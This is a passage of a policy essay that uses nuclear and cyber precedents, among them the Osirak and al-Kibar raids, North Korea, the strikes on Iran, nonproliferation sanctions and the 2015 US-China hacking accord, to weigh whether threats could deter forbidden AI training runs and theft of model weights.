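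For AI training, the more useful precedent is the 2013 deal in which Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. An enforcer reluctant to bomb a data centre could accept the surrender of its chips, which inspectors can count and remove as they did the chemicals. The violator could still keep smaller clusters for lawful work and misuse them, as Syria did with chlorine. Stolen weights don't allow such a deal, because the thief may have kept a copy. The US strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 are a poor precedent for deterring either training or theft, because Syria could do little to hit back, which made the penalty unusually easy to impose.

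### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Israel had pressed France to stop supplying the reactor, but it announced its general red line only after the raid, when Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction.

Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor succeeded as a military operation, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear programme is much less clear. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, found that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

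After Israel's strike, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear centre, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The article uses the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. Iraq did not get its bomb, largely because it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, which Israel could not have planned on.

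Defenders of the raid can answer that Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway, with a working reactor to help him. Critics doubt that the reactor would have helped much. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and its foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel if they had caught Iraq making it. Archival evidence cannot fully settle the dispute, because it depends on what Iraq would have done without the raid.

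Israel's second raid on a reactor, in September 2007, had a better result. Its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. American officials later said it was a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build, and in 2011 the IAEA judged that it very likely was a reactor. President Bush had declined to order an American strike, partly because American intelligence had not found the rest of a weapons programme. Israel made no public threat beforehand and did not officially admit the raid until 2018.

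Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and did not retaliate. It does not appear to have built another. Israel's silence probably made it easier for Assad to do nothing, as he had no public humiliation to avenge. Because Israel gave no warning, Syria also had no reason to move or protect the reactor. But Syria depended on foreign builders and slid into civil war less than four years later, so secrecy may explain only part of the result.

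An attack on an AI project could turn out like the raid on Syria or the one on Iraq. A country that had imported its chips and hired foreign engineers would be in something like Syria's position. China or the United States would be much better placed than Iraq was in 1981, because their engineers already know how to train frontier models, while Iraq still had to learn how to enrich uranium. Braut-Hegghammer's finding also points to a danger that estimates of delay leave out. A government that was only hedging, or developing AI mainly for commerce, might respond to an attack by starting the secret superintelligence project that the enforcer had feared. Neither raid is much of a guide to dealing with stolen weights, because weights can be copied and so don't present a single target like a half-built reactor.

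### North Korea's successive lines

In May 2003, President Bush and South Korean President Roh Moo-hyun said they would "not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea". When North Korea tested one in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Bush drew another red line, saying he would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. North Korea was already helping Syria build a nuclear reactor. After American officials made this public in 2008, the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism as part of talks on disarmament.

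In January 2017, President-elect Trump wrote "It won't happen!" about a North Korean weapon able to reach the United States. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile that July and its most powerful nuclear bomb in September. The Security Council tightened sanctions, and Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, the following year, but North Korea kept its weapons.

The American threats lacked credibility because so many people live within range of North Korean retaliation. Artillery near the border can hit parts of greater Seoul, home to about half of South Korea's population, and the danger increased with every weapon North Korea built. Sanctions did not make up for this, because North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose, and its main trading partner, China, feared that the North Korean state would collapse. The declarations may still have affected American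 leaders despite these retreats, but the pressure to keep their word was clearly weaker than the fear of war.

North Korea's nuclear programme is the closest nuclear parallel to an American or Chinese threat against the other's AI training. In both cases, the violator can retaliate, and an enforcer that has tolerated one step draws the next line further on. But North Korea took decades to get from its first reactors to a missile that could carry a warhead across the Pacific, so its enemies had time to adapt and to deter it from using the weapon. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner permanent dominance would say that rivals would have no such time with AI.

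Bush warned North Korea against transferring nuclear weapons or material. The reactor it helped Syria build arguably fell outside that warning, so he could leave the violation unpunished without openly breaking his word. A threat against anyone who "steals" weights might similarly fail to cover a government that buys them from a thief.

### Iran, from sabotage to bombing

The Stuxnet worm was an unannounced penalty for Iran's nuclear programme. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, around the beginning of 2010, but soon had more running than before. The worm may have delayed the programme, but it did not change Iran's aims.

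Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in 2015. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. In March 2025, Trump said there would be bombing if Iran did not make a new deal. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began its attack that day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

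Trump had made a public threat, and he carried it out. It is hard to say how far the threat pushed him. Israel had wanted to attack for years and moved first, and Trump had reasons of his own to stop an Iranian bomb. American officials couldn't agree on what the attack had achieved. In *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, Croucher (2026) lists their estimates from the following days:

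| Who gave the estimate | Setback to Iran's programme |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked assessment | A few months |
| Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary | Years |
| President Trump | Decades |
| The Pentagon's spokesman, a week later | One to two years |

A more useful measure is how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it tried. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the American estimate before the June 2025 attack as three to six months, and afterwards as nine months to a year. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, the attack added about six months.

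The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from building a nuclear bomb. After two months of war, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build one if it tried was still nine months to a year. American forces had concentrated on conventional targets, and some analysts thought few major nuclear targets were left that bombs could safely destroy. The estimate had not changed for almost a year, which also suggests that Iran had rebuilt little. No later American estimate seems to be public.

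Iran's most important asset, about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, probably survived the attacks. This is enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment, and much of it is thought to lie in tunnels at Isfahan. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* judges that the attacks destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 working centrifuges and its only plant for making the uranium gas they use. Iran also had nearly 4,000 centrifuges that were not running, some of which may be salvageable. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that although knowledge can't be bombed, practical know-how can be destroyed.

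The attacks also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. In July 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and an agreement to restore inspections lasted only from September to November. A year later, the agency still could not visit the bombed sites and, Reuters noted, did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. The agency could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran could therefore get further towards a bomb before anyone noticed, though this is not evidence that it is building one.

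Iran has also moved some of its equipment deeper underground. Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges going into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, since autumn 2025. In July, Ben-Yishai (2026) wrote in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity there, fresh stocks of American bunker-busting bombs and aim accurate to within metres. In November, sixteen months after calling Iran's enrichment sites obliterated, Trump said that American forces could hit the complex "in one hour" if Iran didn't make a deal.

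These renewed threats may not work any better. American intelligence analysts expected in July that continuing strikes would not soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Trump had promised not to restart the war as part of a deal in June, but the deal collapsed. In *Can Trump and Iran ever reach a deal again*, Parsi argues that Tehran now sees a strike on Pickaxe Mountain as a step towards overthrowing the government. If he is right, Iran doubts that complying would keep it safe, so the threat lacks the assurance it needs to work. Parsi is a critic of American policy and is interpreting Iranian thinking, but Iran's refusal to admit inspectors fits his account.

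In an attack on AI training, chips would correspond to the centrifuges, and saved copies of the weights to the enriched uranium. The weights would be much easier to save than the uranium, because engineers can send them abroad in hours. The enforcer might then be unable to tell whether it had delayed the project by a month or a year, and its inspectors might also lose access. A six-month delay could matter more in AI, where a lead may be no longer than that. But attacking a great power's data centres would carry greater risks than attacking Iran, which could not defend its airspace or retaliate with nuclear weapons and still choked off shipping that carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Bombing would be even less useful as a response to theft, because the stolen weights could survive the strikes, as the enriched uranium did.

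### When governments decide to attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for a pattern in these decisions. They collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found more than a dozen, many of them plans that were never carried out. They then tested statistically which conditions made states more likely to attack or seriously consider it.

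States were more likely to target a nuclear programme if they had fought its owner before, if the owner was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. For earlier violent conflict, the estimated coefficient was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, a result another team reproduced from the same data. The 95% confidence interval, about 0.9 to 4.8, excludes zero but is wide, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

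Fuhrmann and Kreps found no good evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted heavy risks if they thought a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. This supports the claim that a frightened government might attack an AI project even if it hadn't promised to. But nearly all the facilities attacked were in countries without nuclear weapons. One exception was Israel's Dimona reactor, which Iraq fired missiles at in 1991.

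The plans that governments dropped may be more relevant to a dispute between great powers. In 1963, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about joint action. The Soviet leadership was not interested, and China tested a bomb the next year. Washington had feared a nuclear China enough to discuss war, but it lived with one, and in 1969 it began to seek better relations. A government alarmed by a rival's AI today might also be overestimating how much it would lose by waiting. It can't be sure, because no one knows whether superintelligence would leave rivals as able to defend themselves as nuclear weapons did.

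### The violations that never happen

All these cases begin with a violation or a programme already under way. This selection problem makes threats look less effective than they are, because when a threat works, there is no violation to record.

Suppose 100 governments would start a nuclear weapons programme if nobody penalised them. A threat of sanctions deters 90. The enforcer sanctions the other ten, and one of them gives up. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find one success in ten, although the policy stopped 91 of the 100 programmes. The ten that went ahead are also the hardest to dissuade, since they wanted the bomb most or had least to lose from sanctions.

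The political scientist Nicholas Miller's article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that American sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made military and economic aid depend on a country's nuclear conduct, which made the threat of sanctions credible. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

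Other changes could also explain that fall. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, suppliers of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls a few years later, and the Cold War ended. Miller therefore compared countries by how much they depended on the United States. If sanctions were responsible, the most dependent countries should have become especially unlikely to start nuclear weapons programmes.

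In an invented example, ten countries in each of two equal groups would once have started nuclear weapons programmes. In a later period, six do so in the group less dependent on the United States, but only one does in the more dependent group. Whatever reduced the number from ten to six in the first group may also have affected the second, so only the remaining difference of five is evidence that sanctions deter programmes. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014) reports a difference in the same direction. The comparison is still imperfect because countries that depend on the United States may also have its military protection, and so less need for nuclear weapons.

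Taiwan shows that a threat can occasionally stop a nuclear weapons programme that has begun. It depended heavily on the United States and seems to have underestimated how far Washington would go, and it gave way when it learned otherwise. The threat to Pakistan lost its force when Washington needed the country's help against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and waived sanctions for most of the 1980s. By the time Washington reimposed them in 1990, Pakistan could probably build a bomb. The law was supposed to limit the president's discretion, but Congress and the president loosened those limits when another interest seemed more urgent.

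Miller (2019) recommends that the United States provide sanctions relief promptly when a country makes a deal, and prioritise nuclear weapons over its other disputes with that country. Both recommendations concern assurance, and both have become harder to carry out since 2018, when the United States abandoned an agreement that Iran was keeping.

Miller's findings apply best to countries that have not yet started a forbidden training run and would need American or allied chips for one. The threat of sanctions might lead their governments to drop the idea early, and nobody would know it had worked. China makes some of its own chips and already has frontier developers, so it looks more like the hard cases in which sanctions failed. We also can't learn much from the lack of sanctions against Moonshot about companies that might have copied American models but decided not to.

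Theft makes the selection problem worse because it is harder to detect than a nuclear test. A long period with no detected nuclear tests suggests that none took place. A long period without a confirmed theft of frontier weights might mean that threats deterred thieves, that security stopped them, or that nobody noticed the thefts.

### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole trade secrets for Chinese companies. In May 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with such thefts. In April 2015, President Obama created a power to sanction commercial hackers, and that August the press reported that his government was preparing to use it on Chinese companies. China sent a senior security official to Washington for talks. In September, Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement against commercial cyber theft, and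 Obama's government never imposed the sanctions.

Over nearly three and a half years, the security company FireEye identified 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or working for China. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

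The decline in Chinese hacking seems to have begun too early for the accord to explain all of it. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* dates its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and lists several possible causes, including political and military reforms in China, public exposure of the hackers and US government action. The charges against the five officers fit the timing better than the accord does, but so does Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which would have disrupted military hackers regardless of US action. After the accord, 13 groups were still breaking into companies, and The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) interprets FireEye's analysis as attributing only a small effect to the accord.

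Some of the decline may also reflect better concealment. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports a common view that the hackers were making less of the noise that had made them easy to detect. It also quotes the researcher Greg Austin on a probable move from indiscriminate collection to more precise theft. If FireEye had once detected 70 of 100 intrusions and later detected 5 of 25, its count would have fallen by 93% even though actual intrusions fell by only 75%. A researcher at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, saw new activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, which suggests that some groups had changed targets.

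In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies and the firms that managed their networks. The Justice Department said the campaign violated China's commitment under the agreement. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which Washington had justified partly by citing Chinese theft of technology. The United States does not appear to have imposed the sanctions it threatened in 2015 against companies that profited from hacking.

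Export restrictions, a different penalty for theft, had a much larger effect. In October 2018, the US government put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese maker of memory chips, on the Entity List, and days later charged it with stealing designs from the American company Micron. Jinhua depended on American equipment, and its plans for mass production soon collapsed. In 2024, an American judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved the crime. The listing required less proof than a conviction, so the government could impose it years before the verdict.

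The 2015 accord with China offers some support for making sanctions part of negotiations over AI theft. China made a promise when a specific penalty seemed close, and hacking fell, though the promise explains only part of the fall. Later accusations of hacking suggest that the effect fades when relations worsen or nobody enforces the terms. Theft of weights is also harder to deter than the earlier theft of secrets. The earlier thefts took hundreds of intrusions, so a fall to a few was a gain for the victims, but a thief may need only one successful intrusion to take a frontier model's weights.
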